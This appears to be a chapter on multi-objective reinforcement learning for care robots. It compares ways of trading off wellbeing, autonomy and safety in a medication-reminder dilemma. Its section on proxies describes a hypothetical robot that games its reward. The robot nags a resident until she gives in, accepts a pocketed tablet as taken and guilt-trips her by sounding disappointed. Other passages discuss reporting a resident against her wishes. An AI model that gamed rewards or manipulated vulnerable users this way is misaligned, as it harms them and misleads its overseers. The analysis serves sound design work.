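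London and Heidari give each goal its own number and compare options by dominance, much as a multi-objective learner compares policies. A designer could assign one reward to each of the user's considered goals and treat the minimums in θ as limits the robot must not violate.

The emphasis on freedom doesn't carry over easily to a reward. London and Heidari evaluate the options a person has before she chooses, whereas a reward usually depends on what happens afterwards. Two residents might each leave a tablet untaken, one because she has decided against it and the other because her arthritic hands can't open the bottle. A reward for doses taken would be the same for both, although only the second lacks an option and would be helped by a bottle that is easier to open. To detect a missing option, the robot has to check whether the medicine is within reach, whether the resident can open it, and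 whether she knows it is due.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an objective that measures people's options through their power, defined as the ability to pursue many different goals. The objective combines people's long-term power, penalising inequality and risk, and accounts for imperfect reasoning and social norms. Given a model of how the world responds to actions, an algorithm can compute the objective by working backwards from possible future states or approximate it by reinforcement learning.

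This approach avoids some of the guesswork about v because the designer does not need to know which goal a user has today. The drawback is that the added power may only give her options she has no interest in. A robot that gives a resident access to twenty new games increases what she can do, but if she only wants to see her grandchildren, London and Heidari would class the benefit as weak.

### A formula for autonomy, and what it omits

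Wilson and Tickle-Degnen give a much simpler measure in the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018). They want a robot to protect a person's dignity, starting with her autonomy, because unsuitable help can discourage her from deciding whether or how to do a task. Their example is a robot that helps someone sort pills into a weekly grid.

The robot estimates her need from her progress, the time since she last made any, and signals such as a request for help or a confused look. It rates its own possible actions on a scale from occupational therapy, which runs from 1, verbal support, to 9, complete assistance. If she puts one pill in the wrong place, the robot might infer a need of 2 and tell her that she has probably made a mistake. If she hesitates and looks at the robot, it might raise the estimate to 3 and suggest which pill to move. The score is

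autonomy = (c − |need − assistance|) / c,

where c is the largest possible gap between need and assistance. A perfect match scores 1.

On a scale from 0 to 10 (so c = 10), if a person's need is 6, assistance of 9 and assistance of 3 both score (10 − 3)/10 = 0.7. In the first case the robot takes over work she could have done herself, and in the second it leaves her struggling. Penalising both makes some sense, since a person who can't finish a task has lost some control over her day. But a designer may well think intrusion is worse than neglect, or that neglect is worse when the task involves insulin, and the formula can't reflect either view. Recording the excess and the shortfall as separate objectives would let the designer treat them differently.

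Another problem with Wilson and Tickle-Degnen's rule for choosing an action is that it omits the absolute value. As printed, it selects the action that minimises need − assistance. If need is 6, assistance of 6 gives 0 and assistance of 9 gives −3, so the robot would always choose the most assistance available. Their definition of the best amount of help confirms that they mean to minimise the size of the gap, but a programmer who copied the printed rule would build a very intrusive robot.

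The formula also leaves out the user's wishes. A request for help can raise the estimate of need, but a refusal has no defined effect. Marie, the woman with leg ulcers who wants her drinks fetched, can walk to the kitchen. A robot that judged her need by her physical ability would set it low and count fetching the drink as a loss of autonomy, even though she has chosen to have it fetched. The formula measures something closer to self-reliance. Many people value self-reliance, but someone might reasonably accept help with her tablets to save her energy for painting.

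The score also does not account for how help changes need. Wilson and Tickle-Degnen recognise that too much assistance can make a person dependent. Suppose a robot does so much of a person's sorting that her need for assistance rises from 6 to 8 over a few months. If the robot now provides assistance of 8, it scores a perfect 1, even though she can do less than when it arrived.

Designers could ask Marie instead. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025), a position paper, looks for ways to align a software agent's independence with the autonomy that older adults feel they have. Asking Marie would show that she doesn't mind having her drinks fetched, but she can't report influence she hasn't noticed, so a robot that steered her subtly enough could get excellent ratings.

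### Safety as probability and severity

The safety of an action depends on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Multiplying the two is the usual way to combine them and gives the expected harm. In an invented example, a missed painkiller has a 50% chance of causing harm of severity 1 and a missed insulin dose has a 0.5% chance of causing harm of severity 100, so both have an expected harm of 0.5.

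Sorell and Draper's threshold for overruling the user depends on how serious the harm is, and multiplying probability by severity hides this. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that a risk-aware agent uses a utility function to combine expected reward with measures of risk, and that several researchers have therefore treated safe reinforcement learning as a multi-objective problem. A designer could likewise treat the probability of serious harm as a separate objective.

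Severity also depends on what the user relies on the robot for. In AI-CARING's *Researchers Highlight Ethical Issues for Developing Future AI Assistants*, London contrasts a system that helps someone choose a film, where a mistake hardly matters, with one that person relies on for medicine reminders. If the user stopped keeping her own pill calendar when the robot arrived, a software fault that was once a nuisance can now cause a missed dose. The safety estimate should therefore include the robot's failures as well as the user's.

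Harm to other people needs to be scored separately from harm to the user. Suppose a resident's wish to walk without her frame carries an expected harm of 8 to her and 0 to anyone else, while her wish to smoke in bed carries 2 to her and 6 to her neighbours. A combined safety score would be 8 for both wishes, although only smoking in bed endangers people who have not chosen the risk.

The *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) offers a framework for a robot that fetches items in a care home. The robot's global objective is the safety and health of the people there, and its local objective is to help one resident, Mohammed, relax. If the two conflict, the robot may have to use "intelligent disobedience" and refuse what he wants. The global objective also covers risks to Mohammed himself, since he lives in the home. The robot could therefore refuse him something he enjoys that endangers only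 him, on the same grounds as something that endangers a neighbour.

Objectives can overlap as well. If missed insulin lowers both the wellbeing score and the safety score, the designer has counted the same harm twice and unintentionally pushed the robot towards reporting. One solution is to reserve the safety score for acute events, such as a fall or a diabetic emergency, and use the wellbeing score for slower effects.

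### Choosing a measure and recognising a bad one

For each objective, the designer has to decide what the robot senses, over what period, and whose scale is used to turn the readings into a score. The table gives one reasonable set of choices for a care home, with a warning sign for each.

| Objective | What to sense | Period | Whose scale | Sign of a bad measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Doses taken, sleep, activities she cares about | Weeks or months | Her considered goals, with clinical minimums for health | Recorded doses rise while she is more tired or upset |
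| User autonomy | Choices offered, refusals respected, tasks she can still do | Each decision, and changes over months | Hers | Refusals fall because she has given up objecting |
| Her own safety | Falls, missed doses by type of medicine | Minutes for a fall, weeks for blood pressure tablets | Clinicians estimate the harm; she decides which minor risks to accept | Falls decrease because she stays in her chair |
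| Other people's safety | Smoke, blocked corridors, collisions | Immediate | A standard shared by residents and staff | Incidents disappear because nobody records them |

The period over which wellbeing is measured can change which policy looks best. A robot that talks a resident into therapy every morning may score well each day but badly over three months if she comes to dread seeing the robot. However, a longer period makes it harder to identify which of several hundred actions made her unhappy.

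Most of the warning signs in the table involve a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. Proxies often work until a system starts to optimise them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a robot earns one point for every dose it records as taken, with no penalty for reminders. One policy reminds the resident once and records 22 of 28 doses. Another repeats the reminder every five minutes until she gives in, and records 27. The learning algorithm will select the second policy, because it scores higher and the reward doesn't account for the burden the extra reminders place on her. She may not even have taken the extra five doses. If the sensor detects only that the lid has opened, she can silence the robot by opening the box and putting the tablet in her pocket.

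A penalty for each reminder would discourage repetition, but the robot might pressure the resident in other ways, such as by sounding disappointed. She may then take her tablet because she thinks she has hurt the robot. London and Heidari count it as a form of deception when a system leads people to believe that it has feelings.

Time spent with the robot is another unreliable proxy, though a company may favor it as evidence that customers use its product. Conversation time could rise because a resident enjoys talking to the robot, or because her visitors have stopped coming. Berlinger et al. (2026), who include the chief executive of the companion technology company Intuition Robotics, note public concern about the harms of over-engagement by vulnerable users. Carnegie Mellon University describes London and Heidari's work as a shift from advancing a company's goals to advancing the individual's,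 and minutes of use do not show whose goals a robot is advancing.

The best protection is probably a second measure that the robot gets no reward for and cannot easily influence. A care worker can count the remaining tablets, check the resident's blood pressure, and ask her what she thinks of the robot while it is out of the room. If recorded compliance has risen but her blood pressure hasn't improved, the designer should doubt the record's accuracy. It also helps to imagine, before training begins, the most unpleasant behaviour that would still earn the full reward. For example, a robot that gets one point per recorded dose could follow her into the bathroom without losing any points.

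## Combining several objectives into one choice

A robot that has scored its options for wellbeing, user autonomy and safety still has to choose one option. A designer could instead give the robot a single reward from the start, but reinforcement learning researchers disagree about whether that would be enough.

### The dispute over a single reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its abilities can arise from maximising one reward in a complex environment. The paper imagines a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To do well, the robot has to recognise dirty dishes, predict mess from people's conversation and encourage young children to make less mess, so it would learn all this without a separate goal for each. The paper also cites AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a game of Go and −1 for losing. AlphaZero learned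 to balance territory against influence and attack against defence, which earlier programmers had found very hard to combine.

For a designer of assistive robots, Silver and colleagues' strongest point is that a program with one goal learns the trade-offs from experience, whereas someone who writes several goals has to work out how they fit together. They add that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives or an aversion to risk.

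However, Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is about abilities. They distinguish it from the older "reward hypothesis", which holds that maximising the expected total of one reward can express anything we mean by a goal. *Reward 2022* (2022), a set of lecture slides from McGill University, attributes this older hypothesis to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman. A designer who wants an ethical robot needs something like the older claim. Silver and colleagues suggest that a kitchen robot could develop much the same abilities whether it maximised its user's healthy eating or her positive feedback. But it might use those abilities differently, hiding the biscuits in the first case and serving them for breakfast in the second.

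Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, take such examples as evidence that real tasks have competing objectives. Their strongest point is that a weighted sum, the usual way to merge objectives, cannot produce some good compromises whatever the weights. They also argue that no single number can represent a strict order of priority. Finally, they regard a single reward as a list with one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles single rewards, but not the reverse.

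The claim about strict priorities holds when scores can take any value on a continuous scale, but a robot with only three options can rank them in any order and number the ranks. Most of the rules designers use to combine several objectives also produce a single number. A reader of *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, made this point and suggested that their approach was ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective.

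Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a utility function that isn't a weighted sum has to apply to the accumulated returns, not to the reward at each step. Suppose the function takes the lower of two values, and a robot receives rewards of (1, 0) and then (0, 1). Its return is (1, 1), which scores 1. If the designer applied the function at each step, both steps would score 0, for a total of 0. A designer could still use a single reward by giving it all at the end, as AlphaZero's designers did. But the robot would get no feedback along the way, which Silver and colleagues themselves consider essential in long tasks.

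The reader who raised the objection also pointed out that people can inspect separate scores and change how the robot combines them while it is running, which a single reward does not allow. Vamplew and Smith's group make a similar case. If a robot with a single reward reports a missed dose, its records show only that reporting had the highest score. With separate scores, a care worker can see how much autonomy the robot traded for how much wellbeing, and what it would have done under a different trade-off. They propose a cycle in which the system learns good policies for many possible utility functions and selects one, possibly with feedback from its user. An overseer, either a person or an AI system, then reviews the results and can change the utility function. The robot therefore doesn't have to relearn everything when a resident changes her mind.

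This seems a better reason than the mathematical one to keep the objectives separate in a machine that may spend years in a care home. But Vamplew and Foale's group note that most of the algorithms are efficient only for a small number of objectives, typically two to four. Smith and colleagues concede that adding objectives may not make a system's behaviour easier to predict, because the objectives can balance out in so many more ways.

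### Weighted sums and the compromise they miss

A weighted sum multiplies each return by a fixed weight and adds the results:

u(**V**) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, give the example of a self-driving car whose passenger has a bad back, wants to save money and isn't in a hurry. The weights are 0.1 for speed, 0.5 for saving and 0.4 for comfort. At a speed bump, braking gives rewards of (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1), in the same order, and accelerating gives (5, −0.2, −1). The weighted sums are 1 and 0, so the car brakes. This method is simple to build because any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from the rewards once the designer has combined them into one number.

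The medication dilemma shows what can go wrong. Suppose each option has the following invented returns on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on wellbeing.

| Option | Wellbeing | User autonomy | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.8w |
| Remind again | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Record | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.8w |

None of these options dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. But whatever the weights, the scores for reporting and recording add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or higher. Reminding again scores only 0.4, so it is never chosen.

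Tuning the weight would not give a designer a compromise in a case like this. Equal weights produce a tie between the two extremes, and raising w from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the robot from recording every missed tablet to reporting every one.

The reason is easier to see on a graph with wellbeing on the horizontal axis and autonomy on the vertical one. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them, which here is a triangle. For any choice of weights, all the points with the same score lie on a straight line. Finding the best option means sliding that line up and to the right until it is about to leave the triangle. The last point it touches is always on the outer edge, which runs from report to record through (0.5, 0.5). Remind again, at (0.4, 0.4), is on the inner side of that edge, where the Pareto front bends inwards.

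Deschamps and colleagues use the term *convex coverage set* for a set of policies that contains a best policy for every choice of weights. This set can be much smaller than the Pareto front, and they warn that some researchers use the two terms interchangeably. A weighted sum can choose a compromise if it scores well enough. For example, if reminding again scored (0.6, 0.6), it would have the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.375 and 0.625.

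A robot could toss a coin at the start of each medication cycle and report on heads and record on tails. Its average would be (0.5, 0.5), which is better on both objectives than the (0.4, 0.4) for reminding again. Deschamps and colleagues discuss a similar policy for a delivery company with two clients. If the company serves one client per episode, chosen at random, it treats them equally on average, but in every episode one of them gets nothing and may cancel its contract. Similarly, the resident would never get the compromise on any given day, and staff could give her no reason why the robot reported her on Tuesday and not on Monday. Whether the coin toss is a good policy depends on whether the designer averages over episodes before or after applying the utility function.

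The effect of the weights also depends on the units. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, point out that moral objectives usually have no common scale, so rescaling one of them changes the combined reward. If the designer measures autonomy from 0 to 10 and keeps the weights equal, reporting scores 0.95 and recording scores 4.55, so the two no longer tie even though nothing has changed for the resident.

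### Requiring enough autonomy first

Another approach is to put the objectives in order of importance. A lexicographic ordering works like a dictionary, which looks at the second letter of two words only if the first letters match. A *thresholded* lexicographic ordering first requires enough of the most important objective and only then compares the next. With a threshold T for autonomy, the robot prefers policy π to policy π′ if

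min(V_autonomy(π), T) > min(V_autonomy(π′), T),

or if these two are equal and V_wellbeing(π) > V_wellbeing(π′).

If T is 0.3, reporting falls short because its autonomy score is 0.1. Reminding again and recording both count as 0.3, because the rule caps scores at the threshold. The robot then compares their wellbeing scores, 0.4 and 0.1, and reminds her again, which is the option no weighted sum could select.

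In this example, the designer does not have to set the threshold exactly, because any value above 0.1 and up to 0.4 gives the same answer. A lower threshold would lead to a report, and a higher one would make the robot record the dose. Staff and residents may also find a threshold easier to discuss than a weight, since they can ask how much pressure or disclosure is too much.

The order of the objectives matters as much as the thresholds. A designer could follow Sorell and Draper's ranking, in which safety overrides autonomy only when the likely harm is major, by putting protection from serious harm first, with a threshold, followed by autonomy and then wellbeing. Suppose the threshold is a 99% chance of avoiding a medical emergency. If the resident has skipped a painkiller, all three options meet it, so the robot considers autonomy and then wellbeing, and reminds her again. If she has skipped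 insulin and only a report would meet the threshold, the robot reports. The same rule handles both medicines without requiring the designer to measure autonomy and medical harm on a common scale.

### Penalising losses without a hard threshold

An agent with a hard threshold can stop acting when the risk of a breach is high. Vamplew's group found this problem in earlier simulations, including one in which an agent carries bottles along a short corridor. The agent can hold two bottles, but when it does, it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each square between the source and the destination. In one version, a dropped bottle breaks. An agent that had picked up two bottles could get stuck because it couldn't put one down and its threshold ruled out the risk of moving. A care robot with the same rule might stop at the kitchen door with a resident's tray because any movement could spill her tea.

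Smith and colleagues wanted an agent that puts avoiding losses ahead of making gains but can still act when every option involves some loss. They replaced the threshold with a smooth curve called split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA). It transforms each objective's value x separately:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0
f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) if x ≤ 0

The agent adds up the transformed values and picks the action with the highest total. Gains bring diminishing returns, while losses get worse at an accelerating rate. A gain of 3 counts as about +1.4 and a loss of 3 as about −19.1. An option that gains 3 on one objective and loses 3 on another scores −17.7, whereas an ordinary sum would rate it the same as doing nothing.

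The team tested SFELLA in four small grid worlds against a threshold rule and an equally weighted sum. Each agent received one reward for completing the task and another for avoiding side effects. In the two bottle worlds, the side effect was leaving a bottle on the floor, either broken or still possible to pick up. In Doors, the agent had to close doors behind it. In Sokoban, it had to push a box out of its way without trapping it in a corner. The team judged the agents by a separate score, which they never received, that deducted points for lasting damage. Every agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then ran 100 more with learning turned off, and the team repeated this procedure 100 times. The table gives the average score during training, then afterwards.

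| World | Equal weights | Threshold | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.5, then 27.4 | 1.8, then 36.0 | 6.5, then 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.8, then 43.7 | 27.1, then 43.6 | 28.0, then 43.6 |
| Doors | −0.5, then 25.0 | 3.9, then 43.0 | 4.4, then 43.0 |
| Sokoban | −15.0, then −4.0 | 10.8, then 40.0 | −10.3, then 4.4 |

In three of the worlds, SFELLA did better than the threshold rule during learning but ended up level with it. The difference was clearest with breakable bottles, where in some repetitions the threshold agent's progress on the task stalled around episode 2,000 and didn't catch up with SFELLA's until around episode 4,000. Performance during learning matters for a robot that has to keep learning in someone's home, where its mistakes affect a real person. To test whether the smooth curve was responsible for SFELLA's advantage, the team rounded the values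 into increasingly coarse steps, and SFELLA generally did worse.

SFELLA did badly in Sokoban even after training, apparently because of the scale of the rewards. When the researchers multiplied the side-effect reward by ten, SFELLA scored 40.0, the same as the threshold agent. But multiplying that reward by 100 in the breakable-bottles world lowered SFELLA's practice score to −3.5, below the threshold agent's −0.5. The evidence was therefore mixed for the team's prediction that SFELLA would cope better with changes of scale.

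In a further experiment, agents had to keep up supplies of food and drink. The agent that used a plain sum collected one resource and neglected the other, much as a weighted sum goes to an extreme in the medication dilemma. SFELLA alternated between them. The team then added gold, which did not run down, and compared SFELLA with an earlier loss-averse function that gives gains very little weight. When gold was worth 16 times as much as food, SFELLA spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it, against 40 for the earlier function, and lost only a little food and drink. An assistive robot needs to give gains some weight, because if it only avoided harm, it would never suggest an outing.

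These worlds contain no people, and the team regards them as a first step. The medication example also shows how much SFELLA depends on its settings. With the original returns, reporting and recording each score 0.74 and reminding again scores 0.67, so SFELLA fails to choose the compromise too. Because all the values are above zero, it doesn't treat an autonomy score of 0.1 as a loss. If the designer instead treats 0.3 as the zero point for both objectives and multiplies the differences by five, reporting becomes (3, −1) and scores −0.33, as does recording, while reminding again becomes (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.81. Smith and colleagues list the choice of scales and zero points among the open problems. A designer who uses SFELLA because she can't set a threshold still has to set a zero point, which serves much the same purpose.

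Vamplew and Foale's group describe two other rules that favour balance. Researchers have used them to treat several people fairly, and a designer can apply them to several values. The generalised Gini function sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. With two objectives, it selects "remind again" if the lower score gets more than 0.625 of the weight. Nash social welfare multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, which gives 0.3 for reporting, 0.4 for reminding again and 0.3 for recording. Measuring autonomy from 0 to 10 doesn't change how this rule ranks the options, so it avoids Ghasemi and Crowley's problem with units. It still needs a meaningful zero and can't handle negative scores.

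### What each rule assumes morally

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in wellbeing can make up for any loss of autonomy. With equal weights, a gain of 0.8 in wellbeing cancels a loss of 0.8 in autonomy. If each warm drink the robot brings adds 0.01 to wellbeing, 80 drinks would compensate for one serious intrusion that lowers autonomy by 0.8. London and Heidari object to this kind of exchange.

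A defender can reply that people make such exchanges all the time, as when a resident accepts help with her tablets to save her energy. A rule that forbade this to protect her autonomy would be paternalistic. The designer can also limit how much autonomy the robot can trade away. If both returns stay between 0 and 1, and the weights are 0.8 for autonomy and 0.2 for wellbeing, even the largest possible gain in wellbeing can offset a loss of only 0.25 in autonomy. The limit works only if the designer caps the total for the whole episode, since otherwise the gains from warm drinks keep adding up.

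Weighting the objectives does not work for someone who will not trade one of them for any amount of another, such as a patient who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds. A high weight on autonomy would protect his refusal only until the benefit to his health became large enough, whereas a strict ordering with autonomy first would protect it however large the benefit was.

A strict ordering of values lets a trivial gain in the top-ranked value outweigh any loss in the values below it. Suppose one policy scores 0.9 for wellbeing and 0.50 for autonomy, and another scores 0.1 for wellbeing and 0.51 for autonomy. A robot that always puts autonomy first would choose the second policy, giving up most of the resident's wellbeing for a gain in autonomy she might never notice.

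A threshold resolves much of this objection. With T at 0.3, both policies offer enough autonomy, so the robot chooses the one with better wellbeing. The problem remains for policies below the threshold. The robot would still prefer a policy with wellbeing 0.1 and autonomy 0.30 to one with wellbeing 0.9 and autonomy 0.29. This preference is easier to defend when the threshold marks a real change, such as the point at which missed insulin becomes an emergency, than when a designer has picked a round number on a continuous scale.

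Ranking policies by autonomy but ignoring small differences can leave the robot with no best policy. Suppose the robot compares wellbeing whenever two autonomy scores are within 0.1 of each other, and has three policies with (wellbeing, autonomy) scores of (0.1, 0.50) for A, (0.5, 0.42) for B and (0.9, 0.34) for C. It prefers B to A and C to B, because in each pair the autonomy scores are close and the preferred policy has the higher wellbeing score. But it prefers A to C, because A's autonomy score is 0.16 higher, so its preferences form a cycle. Setting a fixed threshold for the autonomy score avoids this.

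SFELLA gives priority to whichever objective is doing worst. A large enough gain on one objective can outweigh any loss on another, but the gain required rises steeply with the size of the loss. A loss of 1 requires a gain of about 4.6, while a loss of 3 requires a gain of more than 190 million. In practice, SFELLA allows small sacrifices and rules out severe ones. It also treats a shortfall in autonomy exactly like an equal shortfall in wellbeing, which may not match what a particular resident cares about. The designer could give each objective its own scaling factor, but would then face the difficulty of choosing weights again.

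Weighted sums suit frequent, minor decisions in which every option is acceptable, such as how loudly to speak or whether to tidy up before making tea. The user can correct a bad choice, and the robot may be able to infer her weights from her preferences. Thresholds are better when someone can specify a minimum and the robot can reliably measure whether it is met. The SFELLA team itself thinks a threshold is probably best when safety must reach a minimum level and performance is optional. SFELLA is more useful when several moderate concerns compete and no one can name a clear minimum for any of them, provided the designer has tested the scales.

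A care robot could reasonably use more than one rule. It might reject any option that fails a threshold for serious harm or autonomy, then use a weighted sum to choose among the rest. Designers can also build such limits into training.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask a person for guidance if no option passes. Vamplew and Smith's group likewise want a system that is unsure of the right trade-off to defer to responsible humans if it can. This is good advice for a robot stuck at a door with a tray. In the medication dilemma, however, asking a care worker what to do about the untaken tablet reveals that the resident hasn't taken it. Unless the medicine is urgent, the robot should ask the resident first.

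## Training a robot to keep within ethical limits

Once a designer has chosen a rule for combining objectives, the robot has to learn a policy that follows it. A reinforcement learner looks for the policy that earns the most reward, so it will learn a harmful one if the penalty for harm is too small. Mannion and colleagues regarded any such penalty as arbitrary, but Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show how to calculate one that is large enough. Other methods set a limit on harm and adjust the penalty during training until the robot stays within it. Most of these methods control the average amount of harm, which can be low even if a few episodes cause severe harm.

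### Calculating a large enough penalty

Rodriguez-Soto's group calls its method *ethical embedding*. It starts with an individual reward, R₀, for the machine's own task, and a separate ethical reward. The ethical reward consists of a penalty for breaking a norm, R_N, and a bonus for praiseworthy actions, R_E. Norms alone can't describe good conduct because some actions are good without being obligatory, as Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) explain in a paper on a later version, *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*. A care robot might break a norm by telling a resident's family about her health against her wishes, while offering to read to her would be praiseworthy but optional.

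Writing V₀, V_N and V_E for the expected returns from these rewards, the group defines two kinds of policy:

- An *ethical* policy has the highest possible V_N and also the highest possible V_E.
- An *ethical-optimal* policy has the highest V₀ of all the ethical policies.

The robot should therefore do its task as well as it can without giving up any ethical return. To train it with an ordinary learning algorithm, the designer merges the rewards into one,

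R₀ + w(R_N + R_E),

and looks for an ethical weight w so large that every policy with the highest total return is ethical-optimal.

Such a weight exists because a finite problem has a finite number of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Each unethical policy falls short of the best ethical return by a fixed amount. Raising w increases the penalty for that shortfall until it outweighs anything the policy gains on the task. The designer needs a weight large enough for this to hold for every unethical policy.

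The algorithm finds the smallest such weight in three steps:

1. It computes the policies that are best for at least one positive ethical weight. These lie on the convex hull.
2. It picks the two with the highest ethical returns. Call the better one's individual and ethical returns V₀\* and Vₑ\*, and the runner-up's V₀′ and Vₑ′.
3. It solves V₀\* + wVₑ\* > V₀′ + wVₑ′ for w, which gives w > (V₀′ − V₀\*) / (Vₑ\* − Vₑ′).

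The last step only needs to compare the ethical policy with the runner-up. As w rises, each new best policy has a higher ethical return than the one before, so the runner-up is the best policy just before the ethical policy becomes best.

The group's example is a small grid world in which garbage blocks an agent's path to its goal. The agent gets 20 points for reaching the goal and loses a point for every other step. It loses 10 points if it throws the garbage at another agent and gains 10 if it pushes the garbage into a wastebasket. Each of three policies is best for some weight. The returns are small because later rewards count for less.

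| Policy | Individual return | Ethical return | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage aside without regard for the other agent | 4.67 | −5 | below 0.52 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| Take the garbage to a wastebasket | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The threshold is (1.43 − 0.59) / (2.4 − 1.2) = 0.7. With a weight of 0.71, the agent learned to use the wastebasket in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

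The 2022 version uses ethical rewards of 1 instead of 10, so the threshold rises to 7. The method deals with the problem of units by adjusting the weight to whatever scale the designer picks for the ethical reward, but the designer has to run the algorithm again after every change of scale. The 2022 article's account of the training still gives the weight as 0.71, apparently left over from the earlier version. With rewards of 1, that weight would make throwing the garbage aside the best policy.

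### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee holds only if an ethical policy exists, meaning one that is best for both norms and praiseworthy actions. Suppose a robot loses 10 points for reporting a resident against her wishes and gains 10 when she takes her insulin. If she will take it only after a report brings a care worker, no policy can both avoid the penalty and earn the bonus. The method then offers no guarantee, and the penalty and bonus cancel out in the merged reward.

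Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set true moral dilemmas aside. They follow the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who reasons that such dilemmas have good arguments on every side, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. This leaves designers with little help on the medication dilemma, where they most need guidance about which value should take priority.

The guarantee also depends on the rewards being right. Suppose a designer treats wellbeing as the robot's task and user autonomy as its only ethical value. In the medication dilemma, reporting scored 0.9 for wellbeing and 0.1 for autonomy, recording scored 0.1 and 0.9, and reminding again scored 0.4 for both. The method maximizes autonomy and cannot treat a lower score as sufficient, so recording is the ethical-optimal policy. Any weight above 1 then makes the robot record every missed dose.

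The designer can let a weight select the compromise, reminding again, by replacing the autonomy score with a count of breaches of the norm. If the ethical reward is −1 when autonomy falls below 0.3 and 0 otherwise, recording and reminding again are both ethical, and reminding again is better for wellbeing. With a weight w on the ethical reward, the merged returns are 0.9 − w for reporting, 0.4 for reminding again and 0.1 for recording, so any weight above 0.5 selects reminding again.

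Finally, the algorithm calculates returns in advance, so it needs a model of how the resident will respond. The robot must then learn well enough to find the best policy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues note that the environment penalises violations of the norms during this learning but does not prevent them. A care robot should therefore do this part of its learning in simulation.

### Putting several values in order

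A care robot must respect more than one ethical value. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to a list of values ranked by importance. The machine's own task is included as the value of "achievement", which cannot be ranked first. An ethical policy is one that is best in lexicographic order, meaning that a lower-ranked value matters only when policies tie on every value above it.

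In their illustration, the third value matters most, then the first, then the second. Four actions have these rewards:

| Action | Rewards for values 1, 2 and 3 | Total with weights 10, 1 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 5, 4, −1 | −46 |
| a₂ | 1, −2, 8 | 808 |
| a₃ | 4, 3, 8 | 843 |
| a₄ | 5, 3, 2 | 253 |

Actions a₂ and a₃ tie on the most important value, and a₃ does better on the next one. The weighted sum gives the same ranking. Much smaller weights of 3, 1 and 4 would also put a₃ first.

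The group proves that suitable weights exist for any order of values in any finite problem. Such a problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest gap between two different scores, and a large enough weight can make even that gap decisive.

Ordering the values also removes the requirement that one policy be best on every ethical dimension. If avoiding a diabetic emergency comes before protecting the resident's confidentiality, the robot should call someone when that is the only way to get her to take her insulin. The designer still has to defend the order. The weights can also become extreme, because even a tiny gain on a higher-ranked value must outweigh any loss on a lower one. Suppose autonomy ranks above wellbeing, and the second-best policy scores 0.01 lower on autonomy but 0.8 higher on wellbeing. The weight on autonomy must then be more than 80 times the weight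 on wellbeing.

The group tested the method on a simulated self-driving car with the values of safety, achievement and comfort. The journal version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), reports that the car's ethical behaviour differs with the order of the values. In artificial test problems, the 2023 algorithm handled up to seven objectives and almost a million states in under five hours. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of values, so a designer would want to keep the list short.

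### Limiting harm on average

A designer may prefer to state how much harm is acceptable instead of calculating a weight. A *constrained Markov decision process* separates the return R that the robot should maximise from a cost C that it should limit:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

Here C is the total cost in one episode, such as the number of times the robot reports the resident against her wishes, and d is the highest average C the designer will accept.

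The usual way to train such a robot is the Lagrangian method. It subtracts a penalty λ for each unit of cost, so that the reward at each step becomes r − λc. After each round of training, it changes the penalty:

λ ← λ + η(Ĉ − d),

where Ĉ is the average cost in recent episodes and η sets how fast the penalty moves. The penalty rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while the robot is below it. It never drops below zero, and the designer usually sets a maximum too.

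Suppose the robot may report the resident in one medication cycle out of ten on average, so d = 0.1, and η = 0.5. For simplicity, assume the robot finds its best policy immediately after each change. With no penalty, it reports every time, for a wellbeing return of 0.9. The penalty then rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45, which leaves reporting with 0.45, still slightly better than the 0.4 for reminding again. After a second increase, λ is 0.9 and the robot switches to reminding. Because it now makes no reports, λ falls by 0.05 each round until reporting has the higher return again, and the robot ends up reporting in one round out of ten.

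A limit on an average may not produce the behavior the designer wanted, even if the robot follows it exactly. If reporting raises the return, the best policy reports as often as the limit allows. The robot would then keep the resident's confidence nine times and break it the tenth, for no reason related to her health.

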